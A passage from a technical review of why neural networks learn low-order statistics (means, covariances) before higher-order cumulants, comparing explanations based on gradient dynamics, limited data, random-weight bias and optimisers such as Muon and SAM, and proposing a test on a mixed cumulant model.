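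The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another data set, the single-threshold coordinate correctly classified only 95 per cent of inputs, while every other coordinate, now with seven slabs, classified all of them correctly. Fully connected networks reached about 95 per cent accuracy on test data, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the single-threshold coordinate. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

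Predictive value alone therefore cannot explain what these networks learned. Frequency could still explain it if thresholds are counted separately, because the threshold at zero helps with every input, while each boundary between two slabs matters only for nearby inputs. But the explanation then depends on what counts as one pattern, and becomes hard to distinguish from a preference for functions with few pieces.

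Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary, a measure that only partly matches statistical order. The table is based on evenly spaced slabs, with each class spread evenly over its own slabs.

| Feature | Pieces | Lowest order at which the classes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 1 | 1 (means) |
| Three slabs | 2 | 2 (variances) |
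| Five slabs | 4 | 2 (variances) |
| Seven slabs | 6 | 2 (variances) |

The preference for a single threshold over slabs could thus be a preference for order 1 over order 2. But networks also preferred one five-slab coordinate to many seven-slab ones, and under this assumption both kinds have the same order.

These experiments also show what a network relies on at the end of training, not what it learned first. A network that classifies every training example correctly from one feature has little to gain from the others, so it may never learn them. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a classifier that uses only means and covariances still gets many photographs wrong. A theorem by Shah and colleagues addresses timing more directly. It covers a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs contain one single-threshold coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and Gaussian noise. After a constant number of gradient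 steps, the weights on the single-threshold coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly √d, and the slab weights have barely changed from their initial values. However, the proof applies only to gradient descent, so it cannot show whether another training method would also favor the single-threshold coordinate.

### Estimating statistics from few samples

A model may also learn low-order statistics first because there are fewer of them to estimate. The table lists the number of distinct moments of each order in 100 dimensions, and the expected total squared error from estimating them all with 10,000 samples of independent, standard Gaussian inputs.

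| Order | Distinct moments | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 171,700 | 19 |
| 4 | 4,421,275 | 560 |

Suppose the true moments of a given order differ from the Gaussian values by a total of 1 in the same units. The error is then 1/100 of this difference at order 1, about half of it at order 2, and 560 times as large at order 4.

Individual moments are nearly as easy to estimate at higher orders as at lower ones. The product of four different coordinates has variance 1 here, the same as a single coordinate, so a learner that knew which fourth-order moment to check would need no more samples than for a mean. Fourth-order signals are harder to find because the learner must search among millions of candidate moments, and assumptions about the signal make this search easier. Székely and colleagues showed that a learner looking for a single hidden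 direction can find a fourth-order signal from about d² samples, or 10,000 in this case.

Refinetti and colleagues trained their perceptron on fixed sets of examples and recorded its accuracy at the best stopping point. Training on the real rectangles instead of a Gaussian imitation improved accuracy only when the perceptron had enough samples. The rate at which accuracy improved with sample size also changed at roughly the point where the Gaussian imitation stopped being good enough.

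This result fits the estimation account, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of sample size and training time. A perceptron trained on few examples soon starts to overfit, so its best stopping point may come before the fourth-order cumulants rotate its decision boundary.

The two-part code of Marty and colleagues makes the effect of sample size precise. The learner chooses the rule with the smallest total cost

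L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p and N is the number of examples. Suppose a crude rule takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong for 10 per cent of labels, which costs 0.47 bits per label. A complicated rule takes 100 bits and is never wrong.

| Examples | Total cost, crude rule | Total cost, complicated rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 100 |
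| 192 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 479 | 100 |

The learner should therefore switch to the complicated rule at about 190 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested such predictions by training networks to classify handwritten digits as below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. A column of pixels at the edge carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which was a very good clue for any network that had memorised the patterns. The researchers varied the size of the training set and found the size at which networks switched from relying on one feature to another. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Noisier colours made networks switch from colour to shape at smaller sample sizes, and with a larger bank of watermarks, networks needed more data to switch from shape to watermark. The networks switched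 gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

The agreement is impressive, but the researchers measured L(p) by training networks. They isolated each feature by shuffling the others, trained networks on more and more examples, and added up the extra loss incurred before the networks learned the feature. A feature is "simple" in this sense if a network learns it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts which features a network will use from how quickly it learns each one separately. It does not explain why the network learns colour from fewer examples than shape, and gradient descent could be part of the reason. The tests also did not measure statistical order.

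In online training, the estimation account and the theories of slow gradients make the same prediction. Each step uses new samples, so the number of updates and the amount of data increase together. If a network begins to use fourth-order cumulants at step 1,000, it may have needed that much data to distinguish them from noise, or that many updates to build up the weights. The same problem arises with language models, because they typically see most of their training text only about once.

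Theoretical results show that gradient descent and limited data can each cause simpler structure to be learned first, without the other. The gradient-flow equation for the perceptron uses exact averages, so it has no estimation error, but the weights still respond to means before covariances. Kernel regression can be solved exactly without gradient steps, but the solution captures more complicated components only as the sample grows.

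The image experiments provide some evidence that training time matters in practice. The ResNet18 of Refinetti and colleagues finished its first pass through the 50,000 photographs after about 390 steps. The match with the Gaussian clone ended during this pass, so estimation could explain it. But the match with the GAN images lasted for about 1,000 steps, into the third pass. By then the network had been trained on every photograph twice, and the only new data were random alterations of the same photographs. Its later learning was therefore more likely to be limited by training than by the number of photographs. Full-batch tests, which use all the data at every step, address this more directly.

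### What random weights compute

An explanation based on the architecture starts from untrained networks. For example, a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the bias b are independent standard Gaussian variables, the 16 possible functions of the inputs are far from equally likely.

| Function | How many | Probability of each |
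|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 27.7% |
| Copies or reverses one input | 4 | 4.8% |
| Singles out one of the four input pairs, as AND does | 8 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Tests whether the inputs are equal or different | 2 | 0% |

The two constant functions account for more than half of the probability. One neuron cannot compute the functions in the last row, but a network with a hidden layer can. They are the only non-constant functions whose two classes have the same mean and differ only in covariance.

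In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argue that deep networks should favour simple functions because of their parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Results from algorithmic information theory imply that if such a map has a short description and some outputs are much more common than others, the common outputs should be the simple ones. These results do not prove that a given map is biased, but the three argue that the maps of deep networks meet these conditions. According to Refinetti and colleagues, Valle-Pérez's team also showed that the large majority of networks with random weights compute Boolean functions with short descriptions.

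A preference among random networks matters only if trained networks share it. Belrose and colleagues describe two pieces of evidence that they do. Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated how likely each function would be if one drew weights at random and kept only the settings that fit the training data perfectly. These probabilities correlated well with how often SGD found each function. Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several gradient-free methods, including drawing random weights until a setting fits, and the networks still did well on test data. *Deep lifts* (2026) likewise argues that networks can generalise even with "the dumbest optimizer".

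Random drawing is practical only for very small tasks. If all ways of labelling 20 examples with two classes were equally likely, about one draw in a million would fit them all. A bias towards simple functions improves the odds when the true rule is simple, but the method still soon becomes impractical as the data set grows.

Training can also erase the influence of the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the initial weights in a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent for the smallest weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest, although every version fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. The gap was only 4 to 5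 percentage points with the Adam, AdamW and Muon optimisers. A standard SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation eliminated it and gave the best accuracy, 94.2 per cent.

In the two-layer linear network from the theory of small initial weights, for example, gradient flow keeps b² − c² constant, where b and c are a mode's weights in the two layers, so any initial imbalance between the layers persists. Weight decay subtracts λb from the derivative of b and λc from that of c, where λ is the decay strength, so the imbalance shrinks as e^(−2λt). Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes mainly from such effects during training rather than from the random initial weights.

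However, they varied only the overall size of the weights, and they measured accuracy rather than the simplicity of the functions. Their result also concerns the end of training, while the match with Gaussian data ends very early. They measure accumulated weight decay as λ times the sum of the step sizes. In their experiments, a total of 0.94 still left a gap of 17.4 points, and a total of 4.7 reduced the gap to below one point. In the first 50 steps of Refinetti and colleagues' ResNet18, the total was about 0.0001, or about 0.001 allowing for momentum. Weight decay had therefore erased almost none of the random starting weights by then, so they could still have influenced the early order of learning.

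The pretrained ResNet18 fits this explanation less well. It learned CIFAR-10 much faster than a randomly initialised network but in the same order, and we can infer little about a network that starts from trained weights from the probabilities of functions under random weights.

### From a preference to an order in time

The random-weight account gives each function f a probability after some data have been seen:

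P(f | data) ∝ P(f) × P(data | f),

where P(f) is the probability of f under random weights. Training time does not appear in this formula, and Refinetti and colleagues note that Valle-Pérez and colleagues did not study the dynamics of learning. When a method draws new random weights until one setting fits, each draw is independent of the last, so there is no intermediate stage at which the network has learned covariances but not cumulants. Two methods could also favour the same final function and reach it by different routes.

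The formula does give an order in which functions become most likely as the data set grows. A function with probability 2⁻¹⁰ under random weights plays the same role as a rule with a 10-bit description. If the complicated rule in the earlier example has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it becomes the more likely of the two at about 190 examples, as before. In online training, the network would also learn functions in this order over time if, after N samples, it resembles the functions the formula favours for N samples. A network that learns too slowly to keep up with the data would violate this assumption.

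Another possible explanation is that, at every point in training, the network resembles a random draw from all weight settings with the same loss. Simple functions would dominate the draw while the loss is high, because many of them qualify. As the loss falls, fewer simple functions would fit well enough, and more complicated ones would take over. On a small task, researchers could test this by drawing random networks until some reach, say, 70 per cent accuracy, and checking whether those networks do equally well on a Gaussian clone. If they do, and partly trained networks with the same accuracy do too, the early match would not require gradient descent.

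The link between what random networks compute and how gradient descent learns is exact when the hidden layer is random and fixed and only the output weights train. A single kernel then determines both. Each of its eigenvalues λᵢ is the variance of one component across random networks and also the speed at which gradient flow learns that component, so components that are weak in random networks are slow to learn. Székely and colleagues found that this random-features method did no better than guessing when given about d² samples of a higher-order signal, so the exact link holds for networks that are poor at learning the higher orders.

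## Experiments that change the optimiser, the starting weights or the data

Several of these explanations predict the same order of learning in an ordinary training run. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one part of training and see whether the order changes. They have done this with the optimiser, the starting weights and the data, but few of the experiments recorded which statistics the network was using.

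### Muon and spectral descent

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices that developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and one can write it as G = USVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions paired with them, and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, which give the size of the gradient along each pair. Gradient descent takes a step proportional to G. Muon sets every non-zero singular value to 1 first, so its step is

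W ← W − η UVᵀ.

If the gradient has size 4 along one pair of directions and 0.01 along another, Muon moves the weights equally far along both. In practice, it applies a fast approximation of this rule to a running average of recent gradients. Theorists usually study spectral descent, a simpler version that uses the exact singular value decomposition and no running average.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared spectral descent with gradient descent in two-layer linear networks. Under gradient descent from small weights, these networks learn their modes one at a time, strongest first. Under spectral descent, the network never pauses near a saddle. Each mode's weight in each layer grows at a constant rate until the mode is complete, so a mode that starts near zero has strength t² at time t. If two modes have full strengths of 4 and 1, both reach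 1 at time 1, which completes the weak mode, and the strong mode finishes at time 2.

In a simplified attention model, spectral descent also trains all the heads together instead of one after another, assuming each head starts out aligned with one direction in the data.

### Small batches bring the sequence back

These results assume that every step uses the exact gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, trained two-layer linear networks to reproduce a 10 by 10 matrix with five non-zero modes, using 2,000 data points. With full-batch training, gradient descent learned the five modes in sequence and Muon learned them in parallel. With a single example per step, Muon also learned them in sequence, both with and without the running average and across a range of learning rates.

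Spectral descent responds only to the sign of a mode's remaining error, but noise makes the average push depend on the error's size too. When noise is added to the error, the sign is still right in most batches if the error is large, but only slightly more than half the time if it is small. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, the average push on a mode with remaining error e is erf(e / (√2 τ)), where erf is the error function.

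| Noise τ | Average push, error 4 | Average push, error 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 3.9 |

With enough noise, the average push is almost proportional to the error, as it is in gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz show that a mode of strength s then grows approximately as da/dt = √a (s − a), compared with da/dt = a (s − a) under gradient flow, with time rescaled in each case to remove constant factors. From a start of 0.0001, modes of strength 4 and 1 reach half strength at times of about 0.9 and 1.7, compared with 2.6 and 9.2 under gradient flow. The stronger mode is still ahead, but there is no long plateau. The separation was sharper in the simulation, perhaps because the modelled noise is the same in all directions, while the noise from a small batch is concentrated in a few. In the theory, adding layers also sharpens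 the separation.

They then trained larger models with Muon and measured the effective rank of the weight matrices at the end of training. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after dividing them by their sum so that they can be treated as probabilities. It is 4 for four equal singular values and about 1.2 for four in the proportions 97:1:1:1.

In DeiT-small, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate tested. The effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices in the attention layers rose by roughly 42 per cent from the smallest batch to the largest. The effect was much smaller in a Llama-type language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Quadrupling the batch raised that model's total effective rank from 42,928 to 43,182, an increase of 0.6 per cent,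 which is still well outside the variation between runs.

Another, simpler possible cause is that larger batches allowed fewer updates for the same number of tokens, with about 6,100 for the largest batch and about 24,400 for the smallest. Random matrices have a high effective rank, so weights that have moved less from their random start will tend to keep a higher one. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which makes up for the missing updates, reduced the increase to 0.3 per cent.

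### Spurious features and shared rules

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested what a network loses when it learns features all at once. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, at a position that depended on the digit, so a small convolutional network could classify an image by either the shape or the pixel. They then tested the network on images where the shape and the pixel indicated different digits. With SGD, the network relied on the shapes for longer and still favoured them at the end of training. With Muon, it began to use the pixel earlier and ended up favouring it. A linear classifier could recover both features from the last hidden layer with either optimiser, so the choice of optimiser changed how much weight the network gave each feature.

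With a faint pixel, the SGD network was more accurate than the Muon network on digits without the pixel, but with a bright one it was less accurate. This fits the linear theory, in which a brighter pixel is a stronger mode, so SGD learns it sooner. Dragutinović and colleagues, who also found that Adam was sometimes worse than SGD, present the result as a correction to earlier work, including that of Vasudeva and colleagues, which concluded that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Adam or Muon when the data contain spurious features.

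In two further tasks, a network could fit the training data with or without learning a shared rule. In the first, a linear network received one of four numbers from any of seven sources and sent an answer to any of seven outputs. The answer depended only on the number, but each source encoded the number differently. The network trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. When trained with SGD, it also gave correct answers for the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4. When trained with spectral descent, it fitted the 14 combinations equally well but failed on the rest.

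In the second task, a two-layer transformer predicted sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, such as 1, 4, 7, 2. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also continue sequences with steps of −2, but not when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW. The SGD-trained model failed too when the researchers added layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, or replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

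All of these runs used mini-batches, with only 14 examples per step in the first task, so small-batch noise does not always restore the behaviour of gradient descent. Batches of 14 may not have been noisy enough, or the effect may be weaker when many combinations share a layer.

### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training away from narrow minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) compared SAM with SGD in a two-layer ReLU network. The inputs were random lists of +1 and −1, and the label was the product of the first two entries.

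The number of principal components needed to account for 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden activations was 6.2 for SGD and 5.6 for SAM with ρ = 0.1, the strongest setting. It hardly changed at the weakest setting. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's curvature matrix fell from 6.8 to 3.8.

Their theory is about which solutions are stable once training reaches them. They constructed networks that solve the task by checking the first C coordinates, with one neuron for each of the 2ᶜ patterns of signs. Solutions with smaller C are more stable under SGD, and the difference is larger under SAM. But a network with C = 2 and 4 neurons gives the same output for every input as one with C = 5 and 32 neurons. So in this theory, one network can be "simpler" than another even though both compute the same function and therefore rely on the same statistics.

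### What these comparisons measured

None of these optimiser studies tested networks on clones or other data that would show which order of statistics the networks relied on. In most of the small tasks, one can work out which statistics a solution needs, but those statistics do not correspond to the reported measure of simplicity.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Statistics that a solution needs |
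|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix reconstruction | Growth of each mode | Order 2 for every mode |
| Digits with a bright pixel | Accuracy when the features disagree | Order 1 for the pixel; several orders for the shapes |
| Seven sources and outputs | Accuracy on new combinations | Orders 1 and 2 within each combination |
| Steps around a circle | Loss on a new step size | Triples of tokens |
| Product of two coordinates | Rank of the activations | Order 2 |
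| DeiT-small and the Llama-type model | Effective rank and accuracy | Unknown |

The usual terms can be misleading. The bright pixel is a first-order feature because it changes the average image of each class, and Muon made the network use it sooner. An optimiser that "loses the simplicity bias" in the sense of these studies can therefore make a network rely more on low-order statistics.

The circle task could test the order of learning directly. Each number is equally common overall, and five numbers are equally likely to follow any given one. The lowest possible squared error, summed over the eight outputs, is therefore 0.875 for a model that uses only single-token frequencies and 0.8 for one that uses pairs. The last two tokens together reveal the step, so a model that uses both can reach zero error. If the loss plateaued near 0.8 under SGD but not under full-batch Muon, that would be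 evidence that the optimiser affects the order in which the model learns these statistics. The researchers instead used these loss curves to compare step sizes.

### Starting from pretrained weights

In the best intervention on the starting weights, Refinetti and colleagues took copies of a pretrained ResNet18 and retrained all the layers, one copy on photographs and the others on the three clones. They used the same settings as for the randomly initialised network. The pretrained network finished with higher accuracy than the randomly initialised one, but the copies trained on clones fell behind the copy trained on photographs in the same order as they had from random weights.

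Random initial weights therefore cannot be the whole cause of the ordering. They could still be part of it, because the output layer presumably started from new random weights, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the pretrained weights were larger and contained learned patterns. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer could separate these effects, as it would keep the weights' sizes but destroy the patterns.

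Refinetti and colleagues ask what the network transferred from ImageNet and mention work suggesting that some of the benefit of pretraining comes from a good starting point rather than transferred concepts. They also propose clones that match correlations between features rather than between pixels. A Gaussian fitted to the pretrained network's activations would be especially useful because, according to the theory of the first updates, such a network should first rely on the means and covariances of its own features.

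### What each mechanism predicts

The tables list what each explanation predicts about the order in which a network uses statistics. "Derived" means that the prediction follows from a theorem or a short calculation, at least in a simple model. "Tested" means that an experiment provides evidence for or against it. "Open" means that none of the works cited so far derives or tests it, although others may have.

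| Change | First updates | Weak signals | Spectral bias | Small initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch training on very large data | Order remains (derived) | Order remains (derived) | Order remains (derived; tested on waves) | Stages remain (derived; tested in linear networks) |
| Full-batch Muon | Order remains for one neuron (derived) | Order remains for one neuron, with shorter plateaus (derived) | Speeds become more equal (open) | Stages disappear (derived; tested in linear networks) |
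| Large or pretrained weights | Early reliance on pixel statistics weakens (tested; result conflicts) | Delays shorten if neurons already point the right way (tested; speed fits, order does not) | Depends on the new features (open) | Stages blur (tested; pretrained result conflicts) |
| Classes with equal means and covariances | Slow start (derived; tested, fits) | Slow start (derived; tested, fits) | Very slow with fixed features (derived; tested, fits) | No added delay in low dimensions (derived for ReLU) |
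| Correlated instead of independent latent variables | No firm prediction | Much shorter delay (derived; tested, fits) | Little change with fixed features (open) | No firm prediction |
| Different kernel eigenvalues, same statistical order | Order remains (open) | Order remains (open) | Order can reverse (derived; tested one function at a time) | No firm prediction |

| Change | Limited data | Functions of random networks |
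|---|---|---|
| Full-batch training on very large data | Order disappears (open) | Order disappears, unless it depends on the loss reached (open) |
| Full-batch Muon | Order remains (open) | Order remains (open) |
| Large or pretrained weights | Order remains (tested, fits) | Order weakens (tested; result conflicts) |
| Classes with equal means and covariances | About d² samples in practice (derived; tested, fits) | Slow start (open) |
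| Correlated instead of independent latent variables | Fewer samples needed (open) | No firm prediction |
| Different kernel eigenvalues, same statistical order | No change (open) | Order can change if the hidden layer is fixed (derived) |

The idea that networks learn frequent patterns first has no column, because its predictions depend on what counts as one pattern.

Muon's effect on a single neuron can be derived mathematically. The neuron's input weights form a matrix with one row, which has only one singular value, so Muon just rescales the gradient to length 1. With very small steps, the weights follow the same path as under gradient descent but at a different speed, so the statistics that matter along the path appear in the same order. The plateau shortens because the step size no longer depends on the tiny overlap between the neuron and the hidden direction. This argument holds only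 if the gradient is accurate. When the gradient is estimated from a few examples, noise in the other directions makes up most of its length, so the rescaled step contains very little signal.

In a layer with many neurons, Muon can also change the path the weights take during training. Higher-order terms may contribute only small singular values to the first gradients, and Muon raises these to the same size as the ones contributed by the means. Of the open questions in the tables, the most informative is whether this makes wide networks use higher-order statistics earlier.

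Changing the eigenvalues is the cleanest way to isolate spectral bias, but existing results are hard to interpret. When Ricci and colleagues gave all the waves in their textures equal amplitudes, networks took much longer to learn from the phases. Correlated signals could explain the delay, because equal amplitudes remove covariance structure that might have helped the networks learn. Spectral bias could also explain it, because spreading the variance evenly lowers the covariance's largest eigenvalues, which in turn lowers the eigenvalues of higher-degree functions of the leading directions.

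### A worked test

An experiment on the mixed cumulant model could fill several of the open entries. The model is small enough to run in full, and the experimenter knows every direction the network has to learn.

With d = 100 and the signal strengths that Bardone and Goldt chose for their simulations, the other class differs from the pure-noise class along three perpendicular directions, m, u and v. Its mean is shifted by 1 along m, its variance along u is 6 instead of 1, and its fourth cumulant along v is about −1.65. The Gaussian variable λ and the coin ν are independent in the first version of the data, while in the second ν is the sign of λ.

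A two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons learns to separate the classes. The network is trained on each version of the data in four ways: with gradient descent and with Muon, each using either one example per step or the same million examples at every step. Muon runs without its running average. Practical methods need roughly d² samples to detect a fourth-order signal, and a million is a hundred times d², so a shortage of data should not cause a delay in the full-batch runs. Ten thousand full-batch steps take about 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can perform in minutes. Each of the eight combinations should use the same ten sets of starting weights.

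Measuring how closely the neurons point along v is an unreliable way to detect when the network finds it. Among 512 random neurons in 100 dimensions, the largest overlap with v is already about 0.3. With correlated data, v also shows up in the covariance. With these signal strengths, the second class has a variance of only 0.48 along a direction whose overlap with v is 0.96, so a network that uses only the covariance could have neurons pointing almost exactly along v.

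It is better to test the network on clones during training, as Bardone and Goldt did. One clone matches only the mean of each class, and the other is Gaussian and matches both the mean and the covariance. This gives three times:

- T₁ is the step at which the error on the means-only clone falls clearly below 50 per cent, so the network has found m.
- T₂ is the step at which the error on the Gaussian clone falls clearly below the error on the means-only clone, so the network uses the covariance.
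- T₄ is the step at which the error on the real data falls clearly below the error on the Gaussian clone, so the network uses higher-order cumulants.

Gradient descent and Muon take steps of different sizes, so comparing their step counts directly makes no sense. The ratio R = T₄/T₂ avoids this problem.

The theory of weak signals gives rough values of R for a single neuron trained by gradient descent. With independent variables and small steps, the earlier figures of about 46,000 and at least a million single-example steps give an R of at least about 22. With exact gradients, the two times are proportional to log d and d, so R is again about 22. When the variables are correlated, Bardone and Goldt prove that about d² log² d steps, or about 212,000, are enough to learn the cumulant direction at this step size, so R should fall to about 5 or less. Constants could change all these values, but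 R should be several times larger for independent variables than for correlated ones.

| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| With independent variables, R is close to 1 under full-batch gradient descent but large with single examples | The four theories of training, as explanations that work without sampling noise |
| R is about the same for independent and correlated variables under gradient descent | Weak signals |
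| With independent variables, R is large under full-batch gradient descent and close to 1 under full-batch Muon | Limited data and the functions of random networks, because the data and starting weights are the same in both |
| With independent variables, R is equally large under both full-batch methods | Small initial weights |
| R is close to 1 under Muon at both batch sizes | The idea that small-batch noise restores the order of statistics as well as the order of modes |

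The third result would leave both weak signals and small initial weights as candidates. Multiplying all the initial weights by ten could distinguish between them, because it would not change the directions of the neurons, and so their overlaps with u and v. If weak signals are the cause, R under gradient descent should change little, whereas if small initial weights are the cause, it should move closer to 1. A much larger factor would be unsuitable, because very large initial weights push a network towards the kernel regime, where it may not learn the cumulant direction at all.

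The fourth result may be an artefact of how Muon rescales the gradient. Apart from m, u and v, the inputs vary along 97 directions that contain no information about the class. The full-batch gradient along these directions is only sampling error, but Muon scales it to the same size as the signal. Dragutinović and colleagues saw a related effect in linear networks, where spectral descent amplified the small error left in a mode that had already been learned and made the mode's strength oscillate. If such steps disturb the network enough to hide the signal along v, R could stay large whatever the starting weights. A control run could remove the 97 directions from the gradient before Muon rescales it. If R then falls to 1, the delay came from amplified sampling error, and the result would no longer be evidence against small initial weights as the cause.
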